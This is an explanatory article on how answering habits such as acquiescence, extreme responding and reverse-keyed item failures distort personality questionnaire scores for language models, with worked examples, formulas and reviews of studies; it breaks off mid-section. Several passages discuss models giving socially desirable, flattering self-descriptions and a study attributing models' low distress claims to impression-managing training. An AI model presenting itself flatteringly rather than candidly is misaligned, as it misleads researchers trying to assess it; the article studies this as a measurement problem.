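# Acquiescence, extreme responding and reverse-keyed item failures in language model questionnaires

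## How answering habits can look like flattering self-description

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In recent years researchers have given these models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and have read the scores as descriptions of the models' personality, values or morals. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review this work as a field of its own. (Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes.)

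Language models often come out of questionnaires looking agreeable, conscientious and calm. Answering habits can produce these flattering scores even if training doesn't tilt the models toward answers that look good. If a model tends to agree with statements, or to choose the ends of the answer scale, either habit can raise its scores on these traits, depending on how the statements are worded.

### Items, keys and scores

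A rating-scale questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, and a fixed row of answers to each. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public collection of such items. Its forms typically offer five answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate", and respondents describe themselves as they are now, not as they would like to be. Psychologists use "scale" for both the row of answers and a group of items meant to measure one trait.

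Two IPIP items for agreeableness are "Sympathize with others' feelings" and "Insult people". The first is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a forward-keyed item earns from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". A reverse-keyed item earns from 5 down to 1, so its score is 6 minus the raw answer. The scorer then adds or averages the points, which gives equivalent results.

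Here is what five imaginary respondents get on those two items.

| Respondent | Raw answer, "Sympathize" | Raw answer, "Insult" | Points after flipping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and frank | 5 | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Harsh and frank | 1 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 and 1 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| Always picks the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

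The last three get the same middling score, though their answers contain no information about kindness. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the third row as its reference case, a simple bot that always answers "Agree" and so scores 5 on forward-keyed items and 1 on reverse-keyed ones. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them did answer every item with the same number.

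The all-yes respondent lands in the middle only because agreeing with one item raises its score and agreeing with the other lowers it. A scale has balanced keying when it has as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. Many scales are not balanced, and on those the habit of agreeing shifts the score.

### Habits that ignore what is desirable

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, describe the standard ones as preferences for certain answer categories. Yes-bias, which psychologists usually call acquiescence, is agreeing with statements regardless of content, and no-bias is disagreeing with them regardless of content. Extreme responding means choosing the endpoints more often than the content warrants, and midpoint responding means doing the same with the middle category.

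Misresponse can be seen in a pair of answers. It occurs when a respondent answers a reverse-keyed item on the same side of the scale as its forward-keyed counterpart, so that the two answers contradict each other. A clear example is agreeing with both "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies". "Sympathize with others' feelings" and "Insult people" are a looser pair, because some people do both. Yes-bias can cause a misresponse, but so can other problems, such as misreading a negation.

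None of the four answering habits depends on which answer is desirable. Yes-bias pulls answers toward the agreeing end of the scale, but whether that end is also the flattering one depends on the statement. Meyer and colleagues use a wider term, directional response bias, for a pull toward one end of the scale or toward one labelled option. This term is useful for language models because the pull may be toward a particular word or number and have little to do with agreeing.

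Socially desirable responding means shifting one's answers toward whatever makes one look good. The answers have to depend on what each item says, because the respondent must agree with "I tell the truth" and disagree with "I tell lies."

A respondent that agrees with every item can seem to be flattering itself, depending on which items it is given. One IPIP agreeableness scale has ten items. The five forward-keyed items all describe admirable traits, such as "Have a soft heart", "Am concerned about others" and "Make people feel at ease". The five reverse-keyed items include "Take advantage of others" and "Find fault with everything". A respondent that answers "Very Accurate" throughout would score 25 out of 25 if given only the forward-keyed items. It would score 5 out of 25, the lowest possible, on only the reverse-keyed items, and 30 out of 50, exactly the middle of the range, on all ten.

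A flatterer taking the same three forms agrees with the admirable statements and rejects the shameful ones, so it scores 25, 25 and 50. Its answers to the five admirable statements are identical to the yes-sayer's, so no statistical treatment of those answers alone can tell the two apart. Adding the reversed, shameful statements reveals the yes-sayer, who agrees with those too, but still can't distinguish the flatterer from a respondent that really is kind, which also scores 50.

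Extreme and midpoint responding distort scores less dramatically. A respondent that would, on reflection, answer 4 to the admirable items and 2 to the shameful ones averages 4 after reverse-scoring. If it rounds its answers outward to 5 and 1, the average rises to 5, and a mild leaning looks like near-perfection. A preference for the midpoint lowers the same respondent's average to 3, but raises the score of a respondent that rates itself harshly toward 3, without any attempt to please.

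Scales of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be upset, usually contain forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things", so a respondent with a yes-bias will look anxious on them. Yes-bias alone can therefore produce the typical agreeable, conscientious and calm model profile only if the items are worded in particular directions. The agreeableness and conscientiousness items must be admirable statements, and the neuroticism items must either describe composure or be balanced, which pulls the score to the middle.

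### A long argument among psychologists

Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* traces the study of this problem in people to Lee Cronbach's 1942 work on true-false examinations. Students who don't know an answer tend to choose "true". This habit gives weak students unearned credit on true items, which narrows the gap between them and strong students, but it widens the gap on false items. Changing the proportion of true items therefore changes how well a test separates weak students from strong ones, even if the subject matter stays the same.

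In 1946 Cronbach introduced the term "response set" for a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than he would if the same content came in a different form. A tester can therefore check for a response set by keeping the content, changing the form, and seeing whether the answers change. Cronbach's 1950 paper added remedies. A tester can switch to a form in which the habit can't affect the answers, such as multiple choice instead of true-false, tighten the directions, for instance by telling everyone to answer every question, or compute a separate score for the habit and correct for it. In 1958 Jackson and Messick proposed reserving "response style" for enduring habits that reflect something about the person.

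Socially desirable responding is a response set by Cronbach's definition, because people answer differently when they must choose between two equally flattering statements than when they rate each statement on its own. Messick also lists it as one. This classification is reasonable, but it means that older papers often group yes-bias with flattering self-description. Crowne and Marlowe, in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, already cited a division of approaches into corrections for "faking good" or "faking bad", the analysis of response sets, and ratings of how desirable each item is.

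Messick (1966) recalls in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* that researchers first thought of acquiescence as agreeing with items one doesn't know how to answer. If something similar holds for language models, the items to worry about are those that don't obviously apply to a program, such as statements about parties, sleep or bodily tension. This is a guess by analogy and needs to be tested on models.

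The dispute that made acquiescence famous concerned the F scale, the questionnaire at the centre of *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study of people's susceptibility to fascist ideas. Agreement with its statements counted as authoritarian, so someone who agreed with everything scored as a potential fascist. Bass raised the problem in a 1955 paper, "Authoritarianism or acquiescence?" Reversed items were the obvious fix, but sweeping statements are hard to reverse cleanly, and in 1958 Christie and two colleagues asked in print whether the F scale was "irreversible". According to Messick's article, agreeing with sweeping generalisations seems to be a distinct style, correlated with ordinary acquiescence but also with weaker verbal ability.

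Couch and Keniston's 1960 paper treated readiness to agree as a personality variable rather than a nuisance. It divided people into yeasayers and naysayers, and found the yeasayers more extroverted, expressive and impulsive. Five years later, Rorer argued that response styles were largely a myth. According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), a polemic in favour of balanced scales, his followers rely on the point that different measures of acquiescence often correlate only weakly with one another. If yes-saying were a stable trait, people who tend to agree on one test should also tend to agree on others.

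The polemic replies that acquiescence has correlates of its own, so any finding from a scale with all its items worded one way has at least two explanations. Both sides can be right. Rorer's evidence counts against a general yes-saying trait that people carry from test to test, but a habit that appears on only one such scale still contaminates its score just as much. For language models, contamination of a single scale is the more pressing problem, because a claim that a model is agreeable may rest on one questionnaire and one prompt. If the model was saying yes on that occasion, the claim is in doubt, whatever the model does elsewhere.

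Later estimates of yes-bias in people are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that Krosnick's *Survey Research* (1999) put the effect at about 10%. Kuru and Pasek estimated in 2016 that the tendency affects 10 to 20% of participants. Zena (2021) measured the average shift toward agreement on the answer scale in an online study of 703 Americans. Participants rated personality items from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), half of them with the agreeing answers at the top of the list and half at the bottom. Their answers leaned toward agreement by 0.34 points on average, and the order of the answers made no significant difference.

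Much of that agreement went to flattering statements. When Zena controlled for each item's desirability in a regression, the remaining tendency to agree was 0.2 points, or 3.3% of the scale's range. She estimated that agreement rose by 0.9 points with each step from undesirable to neutral to desirable. The direction is clear enough, but the size is harder to trust because the raw averages for the three groups (−0.2, 0.18 and 0.36) rise much more slowly. She also concedes that most people may have the desirable traits they claim.

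Even a yes-bias that is small on average can affect particular conclusions. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* presents evidence from political surveys that yes-bias changes how common a belief appears and how strongly two beliefs appear to go together. These human figures do not carry over to language models, where even the direction of the bias may differ. Braun found that five models, working on English legal texts, leaned toward the word "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement.

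### Answering as itself, answering as someone else

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes studies that give language models questionnaires to simulate people from studies that assess the models themselves. Only the second kind bears directly on self-presentation. If a model playing a cruel landlord agrees with "Insult people", its answer is good role-play rather than a candid self-description.

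*The Average Patient* (2026) tested how well seventeen models could simulate psychiatric patients. The models filled in clinical questionnaires as patients of a stated severity, and the paper compared their answers with those of real people with the same total score. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that lists nine symptoms, the models reported all of the first eight in at least 99% of responses with totals between 15 and 24. On this and a similar anxiety questionnaire, only 47 to 62% of comparable real respondents reported every one of the symptoms counted. Yes-bias could produce this pattern, and the PHQ-9 can't reveal it because every item counts toward illness. But a general yes-bias would also have led the models to report unusual symptoms, which they did less often than people on other questionnaires. For example, they reported fainting spells in 21% of cases, compared with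 76% for people. The paper's explanation is that a model gives each item the level typical of the named condition. Under either explanation, the models simulated patients inaccurately, and the scores don't measure how the models present themselves.

The other use is complicated because a model needs to be told who should be answering. The IPIP instructions ask respondents to compare themselves with people of their own sex and roughly their own age, and a model has neither. In the study by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, the neutral prompt left the respondent's identity unspecified, while another prompt told the model to answer as a prototypical human and not as an AI. A follow-up by Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, describes the neutral prompt as "answer as yourself". The two may not be equivalent, because a model given no named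 respondent may answer as the assistant it was trained to be or the way people usually do.

In the follow-up, 41 models answered items about distress, loss of control and similar troubles, once under a neutral prompt and once while simulating a human. The quarter of the models that claimed the fewest such troubles endorsed the distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the neutral prompt, and at 0.47 when simulating a human. The quarter that claimed the most rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. A fixed habit of saying no would have lowered both of the first group's scores, so its low score under the neutral prompt must depend partly on whom the models were answering as. The researchers attribute it to training that discourages first-person claims of this kind, and they compare it to socially desirable responding in which the developers manage the impression. They also report that raw scores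 on their instrument correlate at about 0.6 with an index of yes-saying, so differences between models on these scales still reflect both what a model will claim about itself and how readily it agrees.

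## Designing the questionnaire: item direction, desirability and answer options

A researcher can write and administer a questionnaire so that a language model's tendency to answer "yes" or "5" shows up in the answers and mostly cancels out of the scores, but no questionnaire can prevent it.

### Balancing the keys within each trait

It helps to write an answer as a sum, as Meyer and colleagues do:

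raw answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the middle of the answer scale (3 on a five-point scale) and θ is the respondent's level of the trait, expressed on that same scale. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and b is the respondent's pull toward one end of the scale. Forward-keyed items then average θ + b. Reverse-keyed items average 2m − θ + b, which becomes θ − b once the scorer flips it. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the final score averages

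(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

Acquiescence bias stays in the score in full when no items are reverse-keyed and cancels out when half of them are. The 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used comes close to an even split. It has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so a tenth of the bias remains.

Each trait needs its own balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items. A questionnaire with 30 forward-keyed agreeableness items and 30 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, such as "I keep my cool", is balanced overall, but a respondent that agrees with everything will still score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

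The same rule applies to tasks in which a model makes choices instead of rating itself. If a test of risk-taking always labels the risky lottery "B", a model that tends to choose "B" whatever the option is will appear risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues recommend labeling the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others.

A balanced scale fully cancels a yes-bias only if answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can shift equally toward agreement. On a five-point scale, a respondent whose considered answers are 5 to a forward-keyed item and 1 to a reverse-keyed item, and who leans one step toward agreement, will answer 5 and 2, because there is no 6. After reverse-scoring, its average is 4.5 instead of 5. A yes-bias will therefore make models with near-perfect profiles look slightly less perfect on a balanced scale.

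Balancing also fails to recover the trait level of someone who agrees with everything. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) raise this objection in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*. If every item of a fatigue questionnaire describes tiredness, a yes-sayer who really is tired gets roughly the right score, while a rested yes-sayer gets one that is far too high. Reversing half the items pushes both scores toward the middle, which makes the rested person's score more accurate but the tired person's less so.

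This is right for respondents who agree whatever the item says. It is much less convincing for those who read the items but lean toward agreement, because their lean cancels out, as in the equation above. Van Sonderen and colleagues also accept that reversed items can expose a yes-sayer, but point out that inattention and confusion produce the same contradictory answers. Exposure alone is useful for studying how a model presents itself, because researchers can then avoid mistaking a middling score with contradictory answers for a moderate personality.

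### Why balance leaves flattery in the score

Personality questionnaires for models often measure the Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). High scores are desirable for every trait except neuroticism, where low scores are. A balanced scale can't distinguish a respondent that just picks the desirable answers from one that has the desirable traits, as the ten agreeableness items showed.

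The equation shows why if we add a term d for the pull of desirability, positive when the statement is admirable and negative when it is shameful. On that agreeableness scale, d always has the same sign as the trait, so we can estimate only their sum from the answers. Adding more items of the same sort doesn't separate them. Meyer and colleagues accept this consequence of their method, which counts flattery as part of the trait rather than as bias.

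What a researcher needs are items on which the trait and desirability point in different directions. The psychologist Dean Peabody worked out how to find them in 1967. According to *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), which extends that work, he classified trait adjectives so as to separate what they describe from how they evaluate, and kept only those for which this was possible. Words about money show the idea:

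| | Approving word | Disapproving word |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on to money | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends freely | generous | extravagant |

Suppose a respondent rates "I am thrifty" and the other three statements from 1 to 5. The average of the four answers, minus 3, gives the bias score. Carefulness with money is the sum of the two answers in the upper row minus the sum of the two in the lower row, divided by 4. Desirability is the approving column minus the disapproving column, again divided by 4. Here are four imaginary respondents:

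| Respondent | Thrifty | Stingy | Generous | Extravagant | Bias | Carefulness | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful and frank | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Flatters itself | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Some of each | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

If the form has only "thrifty" and "extravagant", a careful respondent and one that picks flattering answers can both answer 5 and 1, which makes them indistinguishable. Adding "stingy" and "generous" separates them, because the careful respondent admits to being stingy while the other claims to be both thrifty and generous.

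Pairing "thrifty" with "generous" causes a different problem. The keys are balanced, but both words are compliments, so a model that gives flattering answers will choose 5 for both and appear to be acquiescing. The choice of reversed items therefore determines whether flattery affects the trait score or the bias score, and researchers need desirability ratings for the items before they can interpret either one.

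The four answers also allow one check of whether the three influences simply add up. If they do, "thrifty" plus "extravagant" should equal "stingy" plus "generous", apart from noise. A large gap means that something else is affecting the answers. Perhaps the respondent takes one of the words in an unexpected sense.

Peabody's later studies suggest that the separation is useful. In *Group Judgments In The Philippines* (Peabody, 1968), Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged several national groups on 14 pairs of scales built in this way. The two groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but to agree about what each was like, e.g. that the Chinese were tight in impulse control and unassertive. Scales running from a compliment to an insult would have made that agreement harder to see. *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970)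 re-examined the available data and concluded that evaluation and description matter about equally in the relationships among many traits.

The 1967 study is limited because it left out adjectives about achievement and affiliation, which are close to conscientiousness and agreeableness. The 1984 study returned to them with ten undergraduates, who judged what 120 traits implied on 55 scales. Factor analysis of the scales, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, again mixed evaluation with description, and Peabody had to rotate the factors deliberately to separate them. Researchers therefore can't rely on factor analysis to separate the two unless they specify the separation themselves.

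To illustrate, someone adapting this to the Big Five could try "disciplined, rigid, easy-going, sloppy" for conscientiousness, or "trusting, gullible, shrewd, suspicious" for one part of agreeableness. What counts as flattering may also differ between language models and humans. For example, "obedient" is a doubtful compliment for an adult, but a developer might be pleased if an assistant described itself that way.

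### Ways of reversing an item

Balanced keying and Peabody's design both need reversed items. To reverse "I am talkative", a researcher can add "not" ("I am not talkative"), use an opposite ("I am quiet"), or rewrite the statement altogether ("At dinner I let others do the talking"). Adding "not" is the most common method. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite a count of nearly 2,000 questionnaire items in which 81% of the reversed ones were negations, including words with prefixes such as "un-".

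Reversing an item is different from negating it. "I am not quiet" contains a negation but is forward-keyed for talkativeness, while "I am quiet" is reverse-keyed and contains none. *Misresponse to survey questions* (Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters) distinguishes errors caused by an item's reversed direction, by its negation, and by its use of an opposite concept. If all the reverse-keyed items in a questionnaire contain "not" and none of the forward-keyed ones do, a researcher can't tell which of these caused a failure. Including a few items like "I am not quiet" is an easy fix, and a worthwhile one because language models handle negation unreliably.

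A person of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short", because neither describes the range in between. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* argues from cases like this that seemingly contradictory answers may be logical for someone in the middle of a trait. A model with a moderate disposition could give such answers and be wrongly judged to have a no-bias or yes-bias.

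People's answers to an item and its negation aren't exact opposites, even though anyone who rejects "I am tall" ought to accept "I am not tall". *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study that reworded negative items as positive ones with the same content. The coefficient of agreement between the two versions, which would be 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.35 to 0.76. The paper also cites confusion rates as high as 53% for negatively worded items among children in grades 3 to 5. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* warn that a simple "not" carries the greater risk of confusion, and that negatively worded items distinguish less well between respondents.

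A full rewrite avoids both problems but changes what the item is about, which is why "Insult people" is only a loose opposite of "Sympathize with others' feelings". That change can also be an advantage. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2012) lists better coverage of a concept among the benefits of reversed items, along with controlling yes-bias and disrupting thoughtless answering.

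### What reversed items cost in people

Weijters and Baumgartner recommend that researchers keep using reversed items, but cautiously, because they can make scales less reliable and complicate their structure. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) found that misresponse averaged about 20% across four experiments and a re-examination of published data. Earlier simulations had suggested that half this rate was enough to cause problems. A common problem is a false second factor, in which the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of a single trait look like two traits.

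*To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) lists studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly. The studies differed in method, respondent age and country, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

Van Sonderen and colleagues object most strongly to reversing items. They analysed the answers of 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a 20-item fatigue questionnaire, in which half the items describe fitness ("I am rested") and half describe fatigue ("I tire easily"). They reasoned that if reversal is harmless, two oppositely worded items about the same aspect of fatigue should agree better, once one is reverse-scored, than two items worded in the same direction about slightly different aspects. They also counted how often a patient's answers to a pair were at least three points apart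 on the five-point scale.

Items on the same aspect but in opposite directions showed such large discrepancies in 2.0 to 9.9% of patients, compared with 1.9 to 10.6% for items in the same direction but on different aspects. Across the ten pairs of each sort, the discrepancy rates average about 5.4% and 5.0%, and the correlations 0.63 and 0.65. The researchers interpreted this as an adverse effect of reversal, which seems a fair description of the direction of the differences. But the differences are tiny, and the paired items are not exact opposites. The results are stronger evidence that reversal didn't improve consistency than that it did much damage. The questionnaire also reverses items by using opposites rather than negations, so the results don't show how much harm adding "not" would have done.

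Their recommendation to word all items in one direction has a more basic problem. They judge a scale partly by how well its items correlate with one another. A yes-bias raises correlations among items worded the same way, so a scale distorted by this bias can score better on this criterion than one free of it. The risk may be tolerable with human patients who mostly answer by content, but it is far greater with language models, since the one-directional scales looked the most consistent in the 56-model study.

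The problems reversed items cause in people are still a useful guide to writing them. Reversing an item with an opposite term or a careful rewrite is safer than adding "not", and researchers should check whether a person or model could honestly agree with both items in a pair. The 2025 guidelines advise using reversed items sparingly, which conflicts with reversing half the items. I expect balance to be worth more with models than with people, because models don't get bored or skim long forms, though they may misread reversed items for other reasons.

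### Answer labels, instructions and the order of options

Details of how items are presented that a person would barely notice can change a model's answers. According to *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) had already found that the design of the answer options shifts responses. The 2026 study compares such shifts with the effect of what a questionnaire is supposed to measure.

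One study tested 13 small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on two personality questionnaires. Each model played five different characters. For every character, the study used five equivalent versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining these gives 625 prompts per item and character, all of which ought to get the same answer. The study measured the difference between two sets of answer probabilities by how far, in scale steps, probability would have to move to turn one set into the other.

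On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed on average by between 0.50 steps (Ministral-3-3B) and 1.05 steps (Qwen3-0.6B), where one step is the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Changing the instruction or the symbols generally mattered more than paraphrasing the item. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to symbols. On many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than changing the character did.

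These figures combine four kinds of change and come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't measure the size of a label effect in a leading chatbot. The study also didn't vary the order of the options.

The best recent evidence on option order comes from *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a test of authoritarian leanings that gives 15 human questionnaires to 17 models. When models had to pick an option, reversing the order raised the average rate of authoritarian answers by 0.03 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.13). The models' ranking also stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two orders. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that order has no significant effect on their results.

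That conclusion holds for the averages, but individual answers may still have changed. The questionnaires mix authoritarian statements with reversed ones, so a bias toward the last option would make answers more authoritarian on some items and less so on others, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. Opposite biases in different models could cancel out too. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, reversed the answer options of the Big Five Inventory and found a weighted kappa of 0.401 between the two sets of answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). Those models are now well out of date, but the contrast is a good reason to report changes item by item as well as in the average.

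### Free text or token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A researcher can read the probabilities of the answers "1" to "5", force the model to output one of the valid options, or let it write freely and then classify the text.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods by having ten open-weight models predict how Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. It presented the options in full or with index letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well each model's answers agreed across these four formats. The values below are again kappas, in a version for more than two sets of answers.

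| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Forced choice of a valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, how much the format matters depends heavily on how the answer is collected. Ahnert and colleagues interpret the low agreement of the probability methods as a sign of bias involving particular options, such as the letter A. Their models were predicting other people's answers, so the exact values may not carry over to self-description. Still, Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that part of the instability they found may come from their use of token probabilities.

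One drawback of free text is that some answers fit none of the options, though good instructions keep these rare. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) discarded 1.99% of answers as unclassifiable with the simpler of their two classifiers under a plain, human-style prompt, and 1.17% when they asked for a fixed data format.

The classifier is a larger worry. In the open-answer version of their test, Einwiller and colleagues let the models reason at length and had three other models judge whether the answers were authoritarian. Compared with human annotations, this panel detected only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the false-positive rate from the observed rate and divide by the difference between the detection and false-positive rates, 0.35. This turns an observed rate of 10% into 20% and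 nearly triples any error in the observed rate.

Even so, the open answers matched behaviour more closely. Across 14 models, the rate of authoritarian open answers correlated at 0.65 with the authoritarian rate in realistic writing tasks, compared with 0.01 for forced choices. With so few models, the intervals are very wide (0.02 to 0.91 for open answers, −0.47 to 0.61 for forced choices). Forced choices are stable and easy to score, which makes them suitable for measuring answering habits, but these results give little reason to trust them to predict what a model will write.

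### One item at a time or many together

People see a questionnaire as a whole, but a model can receive each item in a fresh conversation or all of them in one. In a shared conversation, the model's input includes the earlier items and answers, so it can repeat its last number or give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. The number of items shown together can also change how socially desirable the answers are.

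Fresh conversations remove these influences. Van Sonderen and colleagues suggest presenting reversed and ordinary items separately, because people may not notice when a reversed item follows an ordinary one. Asking one item per conversation also avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues used this arrangement for their main results, then varied it together with the order of the options and the choice between generated text and token probabilities. In all ten conditions they tried, models' answers looked consistent on one-directional scales and much less so on balanced ones. So balanced items are still needed, even though changing the administration can shift a model's answers considerably.

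### Flipping the answer scale on half the items

Writing good reversed items takes a lot of work, and Meyer and colleagues suggest a possible shortcut that they have not tested. Researchers could keep the items as they are but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means "Very Accurate" for some items and "Very Inaccurate" for the others. A model that tends to answer 5 will then agree with half the statements and disagree with the rest, so the tendency cancels out in the score. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't achieve this, because the same model would go from agreeing with everything to disagreeing with everything.

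The shortcut works only for a pull toward a number or a position. A model drawn to the words "Very Accurate" will follow them to whichever end they occupy and will still agree with every item. Braun's finding that models leaned toward the word "no" is a reminder that words can attract too. To catch both, a researcher would have to combine flipped scales with reverse-keyed items. These are the raw numbers that four imaginary respondents would give:

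| Respondent | Forward-keyed, usual scale | Forward-keyed, flipped scale | Reverse-keyed, usual scale | Reverse-keyed, flipped scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on the trait | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Always picks 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| High on the trait, overlooks the flip | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Without the reverse-keyed items, the first two rows would be identical. The method is most likely to fail as shown in the last row, because 5 so often stands for strong agreement that a model may answer as if it still did. The 2025 guidelines advise against mixing item stems and response options in questionnaires for people because many respondents find it confusing. An easy way to test whether it also confuses models is to give them the same items with both versions of the scale and look for the pattern in the last row. Flipping the scale is no substitute for Peabody's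 crossed items, because a respondent who simply chooses the desirable answers would show the same pattern as one who is high on a desirable trait.

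## Measuring yes-bias and no-bias

A bias toward agreeing raises the trait score on forward-keyed items and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones, so the gap between the two scores measures the bias. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* used this gap to compare three models with about a million people, and found that all three models were biased toward agreeing. Later studies with legal and logical questions reported a bias toward "no", or biases in both directions. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different kinds of bias.

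### An index of agreement

After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, the scorer calculates

agree bias = average of the forward-keyed items − average of the flipped reverse-keyed items

A respondent that answers 5 to everything averages 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed items after their scores are flipped, so its agree bias is 4, the highest possible. One that always answers 4 ("slightly agree") gets 4 − 2 = 2, and one that always answers 1 gets 1 − 5 = −4. An honest respondent should get about 0 whatever its personality, because both averages estimate the same trait. In the equation for balanced scales, these averages are θ + b and θ − b, so the agree bias is 2b, twice the respondent's lean toward agreeing on a single item.

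The human answers came from 1,015,342 people who filled in a 50-item IPIP questionnaire online. Their average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored 1.5, a lean of about three quarters of a step toward agreement on every item. Values as high as 1.5 are rare among people (p < 0.005). GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

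The paper tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, all several generations old, so its results are historical. The index is still useful, and anyone with a mixed-key questionnaire can calculate it.

The index understates the lean of models with extreme profiles because the answer scale ends at 5. A respondent that leans one step toward agreement, and whose answers would otherwise be 5 and 1, scores 1 instead of 2.

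The formula also pools items from all traits, which can make the index show a bias where there is none. Suppose a form has ten agreeableness items, eight of them forward-keyed, and ten emotional stability items, two of them forward-keyed. A frank respondent at 5 on agreeableness and 3 on stability averages 4.6 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items after their scores are flipped. The index is 1.2, even though the respondent has no yes-bias or no-bias. Calculating the index separately for each trait and then averaging the results avoids the problem.

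The paper's prompt template numbered its options from "1: Disagree" to "5: Agree", so a model biased toward high numbers would get the same index as one biased toward agreeing. The paper also scored any reply outside the five options as 3, which moves the index toward zero.

### Agreeing, saying "yes" and choosing a high number

Whether these habits look alike depends on how the question is asked. Below, three imaginary respondents answer the same question about talkativeness in four forms. Each has one habit and ignores the content. A dash means that the habit doesn't apply to that form.

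| Question | Accepts every statement | Prefers the word "yes" | Prefers high numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am talkative" (1 = disagree, 5 = agree) | 5 | – | 5 |
| "I am talkative" (1 = agree, 5 = disagree) | 1 | – | 5 |
| "Are you talkative?" (yes or no) | Yes | Yes | – |
| "Do you disagree that you are talkative?" (yes or no) | No | Yes | – |

Psychologists use "yes-bias" only for the habit of accepting every statement. The term is misleading here because a model with this bias answers "no" to the last question.

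A model that often answers "no" to yes/no questions won't necessarily choose low numbers on a five-point scale, where the word "no" doesn't appear.

### Survey questions that suggest an answer

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, looked for yes-bias in opinion surveys. They took 176 two-option questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and rewrote each as a yes/no question suggesting the first option. For example, a question about whether the coronavirus outbreak had left the United States more united or more divided became one that began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested that the country was now more united. They asked nine models each version 50 times and measured how much more often the models chose the suggested answer after the rewrite. Option A corresponded to this answer in both versions, so a constant preference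 for the letter A should largely cancel out.

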